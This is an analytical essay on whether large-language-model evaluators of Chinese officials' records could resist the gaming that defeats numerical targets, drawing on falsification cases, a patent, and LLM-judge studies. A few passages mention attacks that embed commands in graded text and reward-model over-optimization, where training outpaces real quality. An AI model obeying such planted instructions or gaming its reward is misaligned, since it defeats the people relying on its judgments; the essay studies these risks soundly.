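# Whether AI judgment of officials' conduct can resist the gaming that defeats numerical targets

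## How officials game numerical targets and what AI judgment would change

Governments often judge officials by indicators, which are single numbers such as economic growth, arrests made or ambulance response times. They do this mostly because the leadership, meaning the people at the top who want officials to act well, cannot watch officials at work and knows less about each official's conduct than the official does. (Economists call the leadership the principal and the official the agent.) An indicator is easy to collect, and a ministry can use it to rank hundreds of counties on one scale and promote the people who run the best ones.

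Officials game numerical targets by raising the score without improving the conduct it stands for. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. AI systems that can read long records might offer a way around this. Instead of counting, a leadership could have such a system read what an official wrote, said and brought about, and judge the whole. Nobody has settled whether that would be harder to game, or whether officials would learn to satisfy the AI instead. The question matters most under authoritarian governments, which have no free elections or independent press to show them how their officials behave. Much of the evidence on gaming comes from China, where the ruling Communist Party publishes notices about its own officials' cheating.

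Chinese officials, known as cadres, are judged by many numerical measures. People's Daily's *Gansu Keeps Improving Its System for Appraising Officials* (2026) reports that before a clean-up began in 2024, Gansu province put its cities through 69 separate appraisals with a total of 2,556 second-level indicators. Individual officials are scored too. At a district personnel bureau in Jiangxi province, one official finished the annual review with 104.77 points and another with 97.07, according to People's Daily's *Let Results Show Whether Officials Do Well* (2026).

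### Falsification and neglect

The crudest way to game a numerical target is to make up the number. *Three Typical Problems in Curbing Formalism* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua, carries a notice from two central Party offices about faked statistics in Zhangzhou and Nanping, two cities in Fujian province. In 2025 some county and district governments there decided what their statistics should be and then fabricated them. Some delivered "guidance figures" in envelopes, one by one. Others forged approval papers so that fictitious projects could enter the official database, or filled in companies' returns themselves. The National Bureau of Statistics told the two cities that it had found faked data in three of their counties and districts, but the cities still graded those places excellent for 2025. In Changtai, a district of Zhangzhou, the misstatement of industrial output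 was 28.28% for January to May 2026, even after the central authorities had ordered a crackdown on faked statistics. Some half-idle factories there were told not to report less than the year before.

*Bureaucrats, Tournament Competition, and Performance Manipulation*, a study of Chinese cities, finds that exaggerating performance improves a top city official's chance of promotion, and that the exaggeration grows over the official's first term and peaks in its last year. Competition makes the problem worse, since rivals have to keep up with each other's inflated figures. Exposure does not seem to end it. Caixin Global's *Fudged Numbers Revealed as Officials' Performance Redefined* (2018) described provincial and city officials confessing, under pressure from Beijing, that they had inflated revenue, industrial output and GDP. In *Cooking the books* (2026), the consultancy Trivium China went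 through the national audit report and found that 21 provinces and municipalities had inflated their fiscal revenue by a combined 60 billion yuan in a year, a problem auditors had been flagging for years.

An official can also defeat an indicator while reporting it honestly. China's government measures water quality at stations along its rivers and considers the readings when deciding which local officials to promote. A station detects only the pollution that enters the river upstream of it, so local officials have a reason to be strict with a factory just upstream and little reason to bother a similar factory just downstream. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, by He, Wang and Zhang, used this difference in incentives to measure what regulation costs firms. It compared factories immediately on either side of the stations, a method known as spatial regression discontinuity.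 Neighboring factories on the same river should be alike in most respects, so a sudden difference between them at the station suggests that the station is the cause. The upstream firms emitted 57% less pollution than the downstream ones and were 24% less productive, according to *Productivity in Polluting Industries*, a summary from EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute.

The neglect in that account could have happened without anyone tampering with a reading. An auditor could check every figure from every station, find them all correct, and still miss the neglect, because it occurs where there are no stations. Changtai's problem was different, because a visit to the factories would have exposed it.

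Gaming varies in how much harm it does, and in *Pernicious Manipulation of Performance Measures in China's Cadre Evaluation System*, Jie Gao (2015) argues against treating it all alike. Gao distinguishes pernicious gaming, in which officials sacrifice the public interest to meet a target, from benign gaming, in which they presumably meet it without that sacrifice. Gao attributes pernicious gaming to targets that specify results, are imposed from above, and carry high-powered incentives. In Gao's account, officials working under such targets know that misrepresenting their performance harms the public, but the system practically compels them to do it. If Gao is right, urging officials to be honest will achieve little while the incentives stay the same.

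Gao uses the public interest as the standard, but a leadership judges officials by whatever it cares about, which may include loyalty to itself. Here, "true quality" means how good an official's conduct is by the leadership's standard. No one observes true quality in full. An evaluator that resisted gaming perfectly would give the leadership what it wanted, which might or might not make citizens better off.

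### China's 2026 campaign

In late February 2026 the Party began a campaign to teach officials a "correct" view of what counts as achievement in office. Analysts cited in Chen's *China shifts cadre-appraisal metrics away from pure GDP growth, resetting mindsets* (2026) took it as a sign that Beijing wanted to play down headline growth figures. The campaign's main complaints were debt, fraud and vanity projects, and its planned five months of study sessions were aimed particularly at local leaders such as provincial governors and mayors. Xinhua's *Xi stresses consolidating, expanding campaign on correct view of governance performance* (2026) reported that the campaign had "basically concluded" by late August. Xi Jinping was by then asking for better "differentiated" assessment, which means judging different places and posts by different criteria.

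Much of what followed still relied on numerical indicators. Gansu cut its index of high-quality development from 92 indicators to 57, which include environmental results, safety and debt reduction. An official there described it to People's Daily as a comprehensive quantitative evaluation. Zhang Yang (2026), in *The Fake Rectification Behind Fake Numbers*, a People's Daily commentary on the Fujian case, put part of the blame on rigid appraisal that stresses totals and growth rates. Fewer and broader indicators are probably an improvement, but officials can falsify safety figures as well as growth figures.

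The faking continued during the campaign. Xinhua's *Central Offices Report Three Typical Problems of Formalism* (2026), a November notice, gives examples from two counties in Hebei province. Suning county had a target for attracting investment from other provinces, so it had local companies take on outside shareholders with tiny stakes just as the appraisal came due. One of these investors paid 1,000 yuan for 0.02% of a company. The county claimed 17 outside projects this way between 2025 and August 2026. Qing county had a target for online commerce and met it by inventing cash-flow records on companies' behalf, which left its figure for online sales off by a factor of more than three. The city that oversees both counties graded these results without verifying them.

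The Party also responded by asking appraisers to judge qualities that can't be measured numerically. Appraisals already covered some of these qualities. The Diplomat's *Changing Cadre Incentives* (2024) lists five criteria for individual cadres, including morality and incorruptibility as well as performance. The Central Committee's decision of October 2026 went into more detail. According to Xinhua's *Decision on Major Issues in Full and Strict Party Governance* (2026), appraisers should judge an official's "Party spirit" from daily work, words and deeds, social contacts and family conduct, and should ask superiors, peers, subordinates and the public.

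*Working to Improve the Quality of Cadre Inspection* (2026), an article in the Party newspaper Study Times, describes how inspectors should assess officials. It recommends that they hold relaxed interviews and listen for what people leave unsaid, talk to residents at random in villages and on project sites, go back to the official's former colleagues, and check whether old achievements have lasted. They should compare what they learn with audits and a close analysis of the economic data, take minority opinions seriously, and support each conclusion with concrete examples. The article treats political unreliability as disqualifying on its own and concedes that "two-faced" officials are hard to spot. It does not mention AI, but an AI evaluator would have to do much the same job.

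### What an AI evaluator would read

AI judgment of qualitative conduct means using an AI system to assess aspects of an official's behavior that numbers don't capture, such as whether a county head handled a land dispute honestly. The system, here called the AI evaluator, would usually be a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language. It reads the official's record and returns a verdict, a grade or a ranking. The leadership cannot see the true quality of the official's conduct, so it uses this output as a proxy score.

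The record can hold three sorts of material, and officials control them to different degrees.

Officials write documents such as reports, plans, project applications and minutes for their superiors, and have every opportunity to polish them. They can also forge them in bulk. In 2024 a district of Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, wanted treasury-bond money for new gas pipes in 15 housing compounds whose pipes had already been replaced. Xinhua reported that the district looked the other way while a company forged a feasibility study, a preliminary design and a safety assessment. The file passed review at two levels of government and brought in 39.08 million yuan.

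Communications are what officials say to each other and to citizens in messages, recorded calls, meetings and replies to complaints. A conversation is harder to stage than a report because it always involves another person. But officials who know that a machine reads their messages can leave things out of them. Figures handed over on paper, as with the Fujian envelopes, don't appear in the chat log.

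Outcomes are the results of officials' actions, as shown by audits, site inspections, sensors, satellite images or citizens' complaints. Officials have the least control over this evidence, though the river stations show that they still have some. It is harder to work out who deserves the credit. Li Kunping, who runs the Party's personnel department in the city of Dalian, wants inspectors to separate an individual's contribution from the group's and short-term results from lasting ones. His article, which the news outlet Zhengzhijian reprinted in *Dalian* (2026), also describes "front-line observers" who record how officials behave on major projects and collect work reports, leaders' comments and press coverage about them. An AI evaluator could read these files in their current form, but it would inherit their bias, since most of the people who write work reports and press coverage have an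 interest in how the officials are portrayed.

An obvious attraction of AI judgment is its scale. The Party has more than 5.4 million primary-level organizations, according to People's Daily's *An Authoritative Reading of the Fifth Plenum* (2026). Inspection teams cannot hold in-depth interviews in all of them, but an AI could at least read everyone's file.

### Two rival answers

The hopeful view is that an evaluator that reads the whole record leaves officials no single number to inflate. In Changtai, changing one figure was enough. If the evaluator had also seen the factories' tax filings, payrolls and power bills, those would have had to be falsified too, and many were held by people with no reason to help. Neglect also becomes riskier, because the evidence now includes complaints from villagers below the monitoring station. Even the Baotou forgery fits this view. Xinhua called the fakery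 obvious, and a patient reader would have noticed that the forged papers conflicted with others in the district's files showing that the pipes were finished.

Human staff already catch some problems by judgment. China Newsweek's *1,200 Cadre Files, More Than 200 Problems* (2026) reports that personnel officers in Long county, Shaanxi, found over 210 visible faults, such as gaps and inconsistent entries, in more than 1,200 files. They found another 70 or so doubtful points only by asking whether an entry made sense given the person's career and the policies of the time.

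Skeptics reply that if an evaluator's judgment decides promotions, officials will work on whatever sways it, however much material the evaluator considers. A close parallel in machine learning is the reward model, an AI system that scores another AI's answers during training. If the other AI is trained hard enough to raise its score, the score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving. Officials also try to influence human evaluators. *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* reports a large field experiment in which Chinese civil servants put effort into pleasing their particular evaluator. Vague standards may not help either. Leng (2019), in *Distorted Engagement with Ambiguous Goals*, found that Chinese officials with ambiguous goals invented their own performance measures.

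An official might also try to influence the people around the evaluator. China's central government transferred control of its air-pollution monitoring stations from local governments to outside companies it chose, which should have made the readings independent. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that local governments then bought significantly more from whichever company had been assigned to monitor them. A contract would not sway an AI evaluator, but it might sway the firm that maintains the evaluator or the office that supplies its documents.

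Few people seem to have argued either way about whether AI judgment of officials in particular can resist gaming. The people China Newsweek interviewed were discussing searchable career records, and none of them proposed that AI judge conduct, though the academics among them came near the hopeful view. Ma Liang of Peking University said that the Party's personnel departments should digitize all their work, and pointed out how easily people alter paper files. Wang Lifeng of Jilin University expected big data to make the selection of officials more scientific. Lian Zhangwen, who chairs a software company, was more guarded and worried about keeping the data truthful.

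The hopeful and skeptical answers to whether AI judgment can resist gaming both rest mostly on research from other areas, none of which put an AI in charge of judging officials. The hopeful answer draws on the economics of subjective evaluation, which starts from the premise that most civil service jobs are too varied and too vaguely defined for precise, objective measures, as explained by VoxChina, a site that summarizes economic research on China. The skeptical answer draws on machine learning and on economists' work on how employees curry favor with their bosses and how people being monitored co-opt their monitors.

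If the hopeful answer is right, faking a consistent record should take an official more effort than doing the work, and the proxy score should stay close to true quality year after year. On the skeptical view, the score may start out just as accurate but drift from true quality as officials learn what the evaluator scores highly.

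## How an AI system turns an official's record into a judgment

People design the steps by which an AI evaluator reaches its verdict. They choose which documents go in, what standard the model applies and what form its answer takes, and each choice gives officials different opportunities to game the evaluation. Nanhang Shuzhi Technology, a Chinese company, set out all of these steps in a patent application published in May 2026, *Evaluation method and evaluation system of assessment object and electronic equipment* (CN121998489A). The application describes how a large language model could carry out "subjective" assessments of managers, meaning assessments of qualities that numbers don't describe.

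Nanhang Shuzhi belongs to the China Southern airline group. The 2025 accounts of the group's finance company list it among the firms controlled by China Southern Air Holding, and the Chinese government owns a majority of the group, according to Centre for Aviation's *China Southern Air Holding Company*. The inventors had company managers in mind, not government officials, though managers in a state-owned group probably resemble officials more than private-firm managers do. The patent application is not evidence that the method works, or that China Southern or anyone else has used it.

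### From file to verdict

The system first collects data about the manager from several sources, along with a "subjective evaluation label" that names the quality to judge. For a county head, the label might be "handles disputes fairly", and the sources might include reports, messages, complaints and audits. Whoever collects the data has a lot of influence, because a complaint that never reaches the file can't affect the model's judgment.

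The software then removes redundant data, converts the rest to plain text, and uses semantic analysis, which works on the meaning of the text, to pull out passages about the manager's work. A long record probably needs a filter like this, but the filter could discard the evidence that exposes a fraud. In the Baotou case, software that discarded the record of the finished gas pipes as a duplicate would have hidden the forgery.

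The National Bureau of Statistics' survey team in Taizhou, China, uses AI to look for contradictions in its labor force survey. Each month the team has to check more than 500 free-text notes, such as "retired, looking after family". Zhang Xuejun (2026) describes how it does this with two prompts, using the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. One prompt extracts the facts about a person's employment, and the other tests whether the note contradicts the answers on the form. The team checks survey data this way, not its own staff, but an AI that evaluates officials would need the same ability to catch a forged file.

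In the patent application, the system then looks up the label in a knowledge base and fetches the assessment rules and past cases stored under it. The cases help because a phrase like "handles disputes fairly" means little without examples, but they also pass on past mistakes. If the knowledge base included the "excellent" grades that Zhangzhou and Nanping gave to places with faked data, the model would be working from bad examples.

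The software puts the extracted text, the rules and the cases into a template and sends the result to a language model as a prompt, and the model returns the assessment. The claims don't require the model to give reasons, though a designer could easily add that requirement. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading long legal answers, recommends asking for a verdict and a quoted passage on every criterion, but warns that a quotation doesn't prove that the answer meets the criterion.

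An official's own words go into the same prompt as the AI system's instructions, so the official could try to plant instructions of their own. Nagl cites tests on AI graders that work from a list of criteria, in which attacks that embedded commands in an answer succeeded 56.9% of the time on average.

Finally, a human auditor approves or rejects the assessment. After a rejection, the assessor's comments go into a revised prompt and the model tries again until the auditor approves. An auditor could therefore keep rejecting assessments until the model produced the verdict they wanted. Officials would then have a reason to seek the auditor's favor, as some already do with human evaluators.

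The system also sets the auditor's priorities according to its confidence in each result, which depends on how closely the language model judges the extracted text to match the label in meaning. Presumably the auditor checks poor matches first. But a close match doesn't show that the text is true. If a county head filled every report with talk of fair dispute handling, the text would match the label very well, and the auditor might check it less carefully as a result.

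It is also unclear how much a human check adds when the model is usually right. People's Daily Online's *AI sparks regulatory revolution in bidding in east China province* (2026) describes a language model that assessed a tender for elevators in Hefei. The model took 15 minutes to do a job that typically takes five experts three and a half hours, and the human panel unanimously approved its conclusions. It was judging a bidder rather than an official. It may well have been correct, so this one approval can't show whether the panel would have caught an error. Nagl found no test of whether examiners correct an AI grader that is confidently wrong.

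### Overall scores, rubrics and comparisons

The prompt also determines the form of the verdict. An evaluator can give a record one overall score, check it against a rubric (a written list of criteria, often weighted), or compare it with another official's record and pick the better one.

Rubrics have the simplest arithmetic. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a paper on training language models, an AI judge decides separately whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is the share of the total weight that the answer has earned:

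score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

Or, with wᵢ for the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ equal to 1 if the record meets it and 0 if not:

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Suppose one county head inflated the county's industrial output figures but did the rest of the job properly, while the head of a neighboring county reported honestly but treated residents badly. Suppose also that the leadership cares most about honest figures and gives them the largest weight.

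| Criterion | Weight | County head | Neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports output truthfully | 4 | no | yes |
| Hears both sides before ruling on a land dispute | 3 | yes | no |
| Gives reasons when answering complaints | 2 | yes | no |
| Keeps complete minutes of meetings | 1 | yes | yes |
| Score | 10 | 6/10 = 0.6 | 5/10 = 0.5 |

The county head gets the higher score despite failing the most important criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubrics in AI training, treats this as a general weakness of weighted sums and calls it compensation. An answer that misses a critical criterion can make up the lost marks on easier ones.

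A designer can limit compensation, but the methods have drawbacks. One method is to add a criterion with a negative weight without changing the denominator. A penalty of 5 for falsifying figures would cut the county head's score from 0.6 to 0.1. Another is to group criteria so that they count only together. If truthful reporting and hearing both sides became one item worth 7, the county head's score would drop to 0.3, but the neighbor's would drop to 0.1 because honest figures alone would no longer add to the score.

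AI judges can miss a fatal flaw in practice too. Nagl describes a Polish study of a qualifying exam for the body that hears public-procurement appeals. An AI judge that had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for cardinal errors.

A rubric turns qualitative judgment back into a set of small indicators. Each criterion is a yes-or-no measure worth a fixed number of points, and an official who has seen the list can look for the points that take the least effort. If complete minutes earn a tenth of the total, for example, an official can gain that tenth with some of a clerk's time. A rubric improves on ordinary indicators because a language model can apply criteria that nobody could count. A count of answered complaints would include form letters,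 whereas a model could check whether each reply gave a reason. Officials would then have an incentive to write replies that sounded reasoned.

*Rubrics as Rewards* also describes implicit aggregation, in which the model receives all the criteria at once and produces a single overall score without fixed arithmetic. The model could give a low score for one serious lie, whatever else the record contained, as a sensible human reader might. Neither officials nor the leadership could calculate what each act was worth, so the leadership might not notice if the score rewarded polished prose or fashionable slogans. Officials could still learn what worked by comparing notes on who scored well.

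Some graders of German law exams award a pool of points based on their overall impression. Nagl rejects this practice because a second grader has nothing to check those points against. The same objection applies to an overall score for officials, especially if an official wants to appeal.

People may find it easier to compare two records than to score either one. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practicing attorneys to judge answers that language models had written to 30 legal tasks, at three intended levels of quality. The attorneys' pairwise choices matched the intended order with an average rank correlation of 0.908 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship), compared with 0.150 for their rubric scores. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, also matched the attorneys' orderings more closely when it compared pairs than when it used the rubric, but Nagl's review puts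 those correlations at only 0.38 and 0.20.

That result probably overstates how well comparison works. Nagl points out that the researchers' prompts made all aspects of an answer better or worse together, while real answers differ in which issues they deal with. Officials' records would be uneven in the same way, like those of the county head and the neighbor. Comparison also has no fixed standard, so it would rank one county first even if every county in the province faked its figures. It suits a promotion, where the leadership must choose among candidates, but it can't show whether the winner is good enough.

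Forcing an AI system to choose can also produce a winner where there is hardly any difference, so promotions decided this way could come down to luck. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models that rated pairs of answers almost equally. The average gaps were 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, and neither was statistically significant. When asked to choose, the models still picked winners, and on many questions the winner changed when the researchers asked again.

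Researchers disagree about whether pairwise comparisons are easier to manipulate than absolute scores. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that irrelevant features the judge was biased toward flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% of absolute scores. But Nagl cites other work in which pairwise judges were more resistant to phrases designed to mislead them. Which format is safer seems to depend on the type of attack.

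### Agreement with expert readers

No published test seems to compare an AI evaluator's reading of officials' files with an expert's. The nearest evidence comes from law exams, where answers are long and can be right in more than one way. The students in these studies wrote for human graders, so the results show how accurate AI judges are before anyone tries to game them. Accuracy may fall once people start optimizing for the score.

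Experts often disagree with each other, so their judgments are a low standard for an AI system to meet. According to Nagl, when 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 German practice exams on an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average. Averaging the grades of many graders makes them much more reliable. In a 1968 study of 17 American law professors, a single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the mean of all their grades had a reliability of 0.96.

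AI judges can do well on such material if they have detailed guidance. In one study that Nagl reviews, GPT-5 graded 205 student scripts from four American law-school finals. When it had a compressed version of the professor's rubric, its grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93. In a second study, GPT-5 graded German exam scripts. Adding a sample solution and a grading scheme raised its agreement with the human graders from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the public-law figure comes from only 16 scripts, and the same additions lowered agreement for a later model, GPT-5.1.

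Open models that graded German criminal-law answers without a rubric or sample solution gave grades almost unrelated to those given by humans. This matters for judging officials because nobody has a sample solution for running a county. Writing a good rubric is also slow. Each item in one Chinese legal benchmark took about three hours of expert work, and Nagl finds that AI-written rubrics are worse than expert-written ones. A leadership with thousands of different posts to assess would be tempted to use generic criteria.

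An AI judge can struggle with an unusual approach even when it has a reference solution. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the AI judge receives the task, a reference solution and the answer, but not the writer's identity. It scores ten dimensions, from the correctness of the result to organization and terminology. Nagl reports that its scores correlated at 0.76 with the average of three human reviewers, but that it disagreed with them most about presentation and about results reached by a different route from the reference. An AI judge might similarly misjudge an official who settled a dispute well by unorthodox means.

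AI judges also tend to side with majorities. In a Thai bar-exam study in Nagl's review, three examiners disagreed about how to read the same answer on a point the grading rules didn't cover. Of 26 AI judges, 22 gave scores at or near the majority's, and none reproduced the minority's reading, which was also defensible. An AI evaluator might likewise neglect minority opinions about an official, which Chinese inspectors are supposed to take seriously.

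Agreement on individual criteria looks better, but these tests mostly use answers that AI systems wrote. In *LexRubric* (2026), a Chinese legal benchmark, the model Qwen3.6-27B agreed with legal experts on 79% of rubric items. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

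*LexRubric* found 79% agreement and a kappa of 0.589, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the items. That kappa indicates moderate agreement, but experts may do no better among themselves. *PRBench* (2025), which tests professional reasoning, found a kappa of 0.589 between two experts and 0.605 between the experts and GPT-4.1.

High agreement can also hide a consistent error. Nagl notes that the correlation can be 1 even if every grade is three points too high. That error wouldn't matter to a leadership that only wanted to rank officials, but it could change whether an official near the dismissal threshold is dismissed.

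### Length and order

An evaluator's judgment can depend on features of the text unrelated to conduct. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges, including leading models released up to April 2026, in about 541,000 judgments. To measure order bias, they showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge should choose the first position half the time. The gap from one half ranged from 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small Alibaba model that chose one position about 69% of the time.

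Consistency doesn't show that a judge is free of this bias. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly repeatable, scoring 0.992 out of 1, because it kept favoring the same position. Leaders who tested it only by running the same files twice would think it was excellent. Running each comparison in both orders easily exposes the problem. It wouldn't show whether the order of documents within one official's file matters, and the study didn't test this.

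Length used to be a serious source of bias in AI judgments. Norman and colleagues cite research from 2023 that attributed 20–40% of the variance in judgments to length, but in their own tests, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They caution that they used one prompt template, on English text, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off. They also tested short answers, and padding might have a different effect in a file of several hundred pages. Nagl cites studies in which human graders' marks also rose with length and legal jargon. Some AI evaluators also favor AI-written text, which could matter more than length now that officials can get AI help with their reports.

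### What governments do with their own staff

Governments have documented very little use of language models to judge serving officials' conduct, although some police forces use AI to review officers' body-camera video. The best-known US case may never have happened. In February 2025 the federal personnel office asked government employees to list five things they had done in the past week. It did so at the request of Elon Musk, whose Department of Government Efficiency was looking for cuts. NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers* cited three unnamed sources who expected a language model to read the replies and decide whether each job was necessary. Musk denied this, according to Baio's *DOGE could use AI to assess federal employees's responses*.

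The personnel office later dropped the exercise and said it would not use the process internally, according to CBS News' *Trump administration officially ends "5 things" emails for federal employees*. The exercise was a flawed way to judge conduct because the employees wrote the only evidence themselves. Later, in September 2026, CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* reported that the US government was about to start using AI to interview some job applicants, which is different from assessing people already in office.

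Chinese writers have proposed applying AI more directly to cadres. An article in the magazine Digital Economy (2026) recommends combining data from many sources into a constantly updated profile of each cadre and using algorithms to reduce errors from subjective judgment, but it gives no evidence that this has been done. Chen Lijun and Zhang Shimin (2026) reviewed research on generative AI in public personnel management and expect better decisions, but they also warn of biased data and unclear responsibility. Among Chinese researchers, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) have come closer to a working example, building a system of several language-model agents to help evaluate undergraduate teaching at universities, though it assesses institutions and not individual officials.

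China's national rules neither list staff appraisal as a use for large models nor forbid it. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, issued jointly with the state planning agency in October 2025, set out 13 main uses that government departments may explore. Two are fairly close to staff appraisal: assessing whether a policy has met its objectives, based on public feedback and economic indicators, and reviewing project documents. Project review might have caught the Baotou forgery. Departments that use a model to assess a county's policies could easily extend it to assessing the county head.

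The guidelines require models to stay in a "supportive" role and suggest ways to prevent errors, such as manual review and cross-checks between several models. Departments must keep logs, guard against planted instructions, and keep state secrets, work secrets and sensitive information out of unclassified models. The last rule could cover much of a personnel file. It isn't clear how far the guidelines would bind an AI evaluator of officials, because they are mainly for government departments and the Party's own personnel departments handle much of the appraisal of cadres.

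Another rule could make gaming easier. Under it, county governments should, in principle, use the models of the government above them instead of building their own. They may use these models to help draft documents. If a province also used its shared model to appraise officials, a county head could write a report with the same model that would later judge it.

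## What it costs an official to fake a whole record

Officials can raise their proxy scores by doing the job better or by making the record look better. Most will probably do some of each, depending on how hard each is. The hopeful view of AI judgment assumes only that faking the record is harder than doing the job better. It doesn't assume that the AI evaluator is wise or that officials are honest.

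Good work leaves evidence in many places without extra effort. When a county head settles a land dispute fairly, there are minutes, a signed agreement, two families who stop petitioning and neighbors who can confirm what happened. Faking the settlement means producing each of these separately, including some that depend on people who are still angry.

### A model of effort and faking

A small model shows how this works. Suppose an official chooses an amount of real effort, e, and an amount of faking, f. Faking here means any kind of gaming, including leaving things out of the record. The score is:

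score = w·e + v·f

The score rises by w for each unit of real effort and by v for each unit of faking. Both are costly to the official, and each extra unit costs more than the one before:

cost = e²/2 + k·f²/2

The higher k is, the harder it is to fake. The official maximizes the score minus the cost. At the margin, effort adds w to the score and e to the cost, so the official works harder until e = w. Faking adds v to the score and k·f to the cost, so the official stops at f = v/k. Real effort then contributes w² to the score, and faking contributes v²/k.

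The table works through three cases with invented numbers.

| Case | w | v | k | Real effort | Faking | Score | Share from faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single indicator | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 80% |
| Broad evaluator | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.765 | 16% |
| Broad evaluator, cheap faking | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.64 | 61% |

Compared with the single indicator, the broad evaluator gives more credit for good work and less for false claims, and it makes false claims harder to support. Real effort rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but the score falls from 1.25 to 0.765. Leaders who compared scores before and after the change might therefore conclude that their officials had become worse.

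When faking becomes easy, perhaps because officials have AI tools to draft their documents, the opposite mistake is likely. The official works exactly as hard as before, but the score more than doubles. The leadership would still get more real effort than it did with the single indicator, but it would have trouble choosing whom to promote because most of each score would come from faking.

That result assumes that faking takes no time away from real work. Suppose instead that a unit of either takes an hour, and that the official has only 1.05 hours, the total that the official with the broad evaluator used when faking was harder. If faking becomes easier and k drops to 0.25, the official moves time from work to faking until the last minute of each is equally worthwhile (w − e = v − k·f). Real effort falls from 0.8 to 0.45, faking rises from 0.25 to 0.6, and faking supplies 45% of a score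 of 0.66. Easier faking now makes the official's conduct worse as well as harder to judge. This version probably fits a village official who does all the paperwork alone. A county head can hand the faking to subordinates, but then they have less time for real work.

### When honest work is the cheapest way to score

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of problem strategic classification. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) describes it as prediction in which people respond to a scoring rule by changing their observable features at a cost. The classic version assumes that people's underlying quality stays fixed, so every response is manipulation. Later work also allows for responses that make people better at what the rule is meant to measure.

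Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a scoring rule can get people to do the real work. Their main example is a teacher who sees only a test score and a homework score. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 units to both, an hour spent cheating on the test adds 3 units to the test alone, and an hour spent copying homework adds 3 units to the homework alone. A student who cared about only one score would cheat or copy. But matching an hour of studying on both scores would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. The teacher can therefore weight the two scores so that studying is the best strategy.

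If cheating and copying each added 5 units an hour, the student could match an hour of studying in 48 minutes, and no choice of weights would make studying worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that no rule that rewards better features, however elaborate, can induce real effort if some mix of other activities produces equally good features for less total effort. If no such mix exists, a simple weighted sum of the features is enough.

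If an hour of real work added 2 units to each of five kinds of evidence, an official who had to fake each kind separately, at 3 units an hour, would need 3 hours and 20 minutes to match it. If one forged dossier could add 2.5 units an hour to each of the five kinds at once, the official would need only 48 minutes. Adding more kinds of evidence would not increase that time if the same dossier covered them too.

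The evidence may matter more than how well the AI reads it. An evaluator that penalized contradictions would fall outside the theorem, because it might lower an official's score for reporting higher output that the power bills didn't support. It could catch a careless forger. But no evaluator can distinguish between two identical records, so it would still fail if officials could fake the complete record of honest work with less effort than doing the work.

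The theorem also assumes that the evaluator's designer knows how much each activity contributes to each feature, and that people respond perfectly rationally. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes the assumption of full knowledge by letting people misunderstand the rule, and assumes that they want a good chance of passing rather than the highest possible score. This fits appraisals that end in a grade, since an official who is safely "excellent" gains nothing from more work or more faking. An official just below the cutoff might be tempted to gamble. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), some people who could be certain of passing by improving choose manipulation anyway, because it takes less effort and might work.

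### What makes faking expensive

A record is harder to fake when its documents have to agree and different people hold them, because one accurate document could expose the rest. But those people also have to be able to refuse to falsify what they hold. When officials tell a factory what to report, as they did in Changtai, a factory that needs the county's permits can't easily refuse. The difficulty of faking a record probably depends more on how many independent people an official has to win over than on how many documents there are.

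Checking every file also makes forgery riskier. Inspectors can cross-check documents, but they only have time for a sample. Suppose they read 5% of files and recognize 80% of the forgeries they read. Someone who forges one file then has a 4% chance of getting caught. An AI evaluator that read every file but recognized only 30% of forgeries would raise that chance to 30%. For someone who forged ten files, the chance of getting caught at least once would be about 34% with the inspectors and 97% with the AI.

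The 97% figure holds only if the AI's mistakes are independent of each other, which they may not be. A forgery that gets past the AI once will probably get past it again, so ten similar forgeries might be hardly riskier than one. Full coverage also produces more false alarms. If an AI wrongly flagged just 1% of the Party's 5.4 million primary-level organizations, people would have to investigate 54,000 innocent ones.

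Evidence that officials don't write themselves is usually the hardest to fake, though autocracies often have less of it. To change it, an official has to tamper with equipment or persuade someone else to lie. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, a 2025 paper on a field experiment in Kenya, found a similar difference on a smaller scale, in that it was harder for people to increase the number of calls they received than the number they made.

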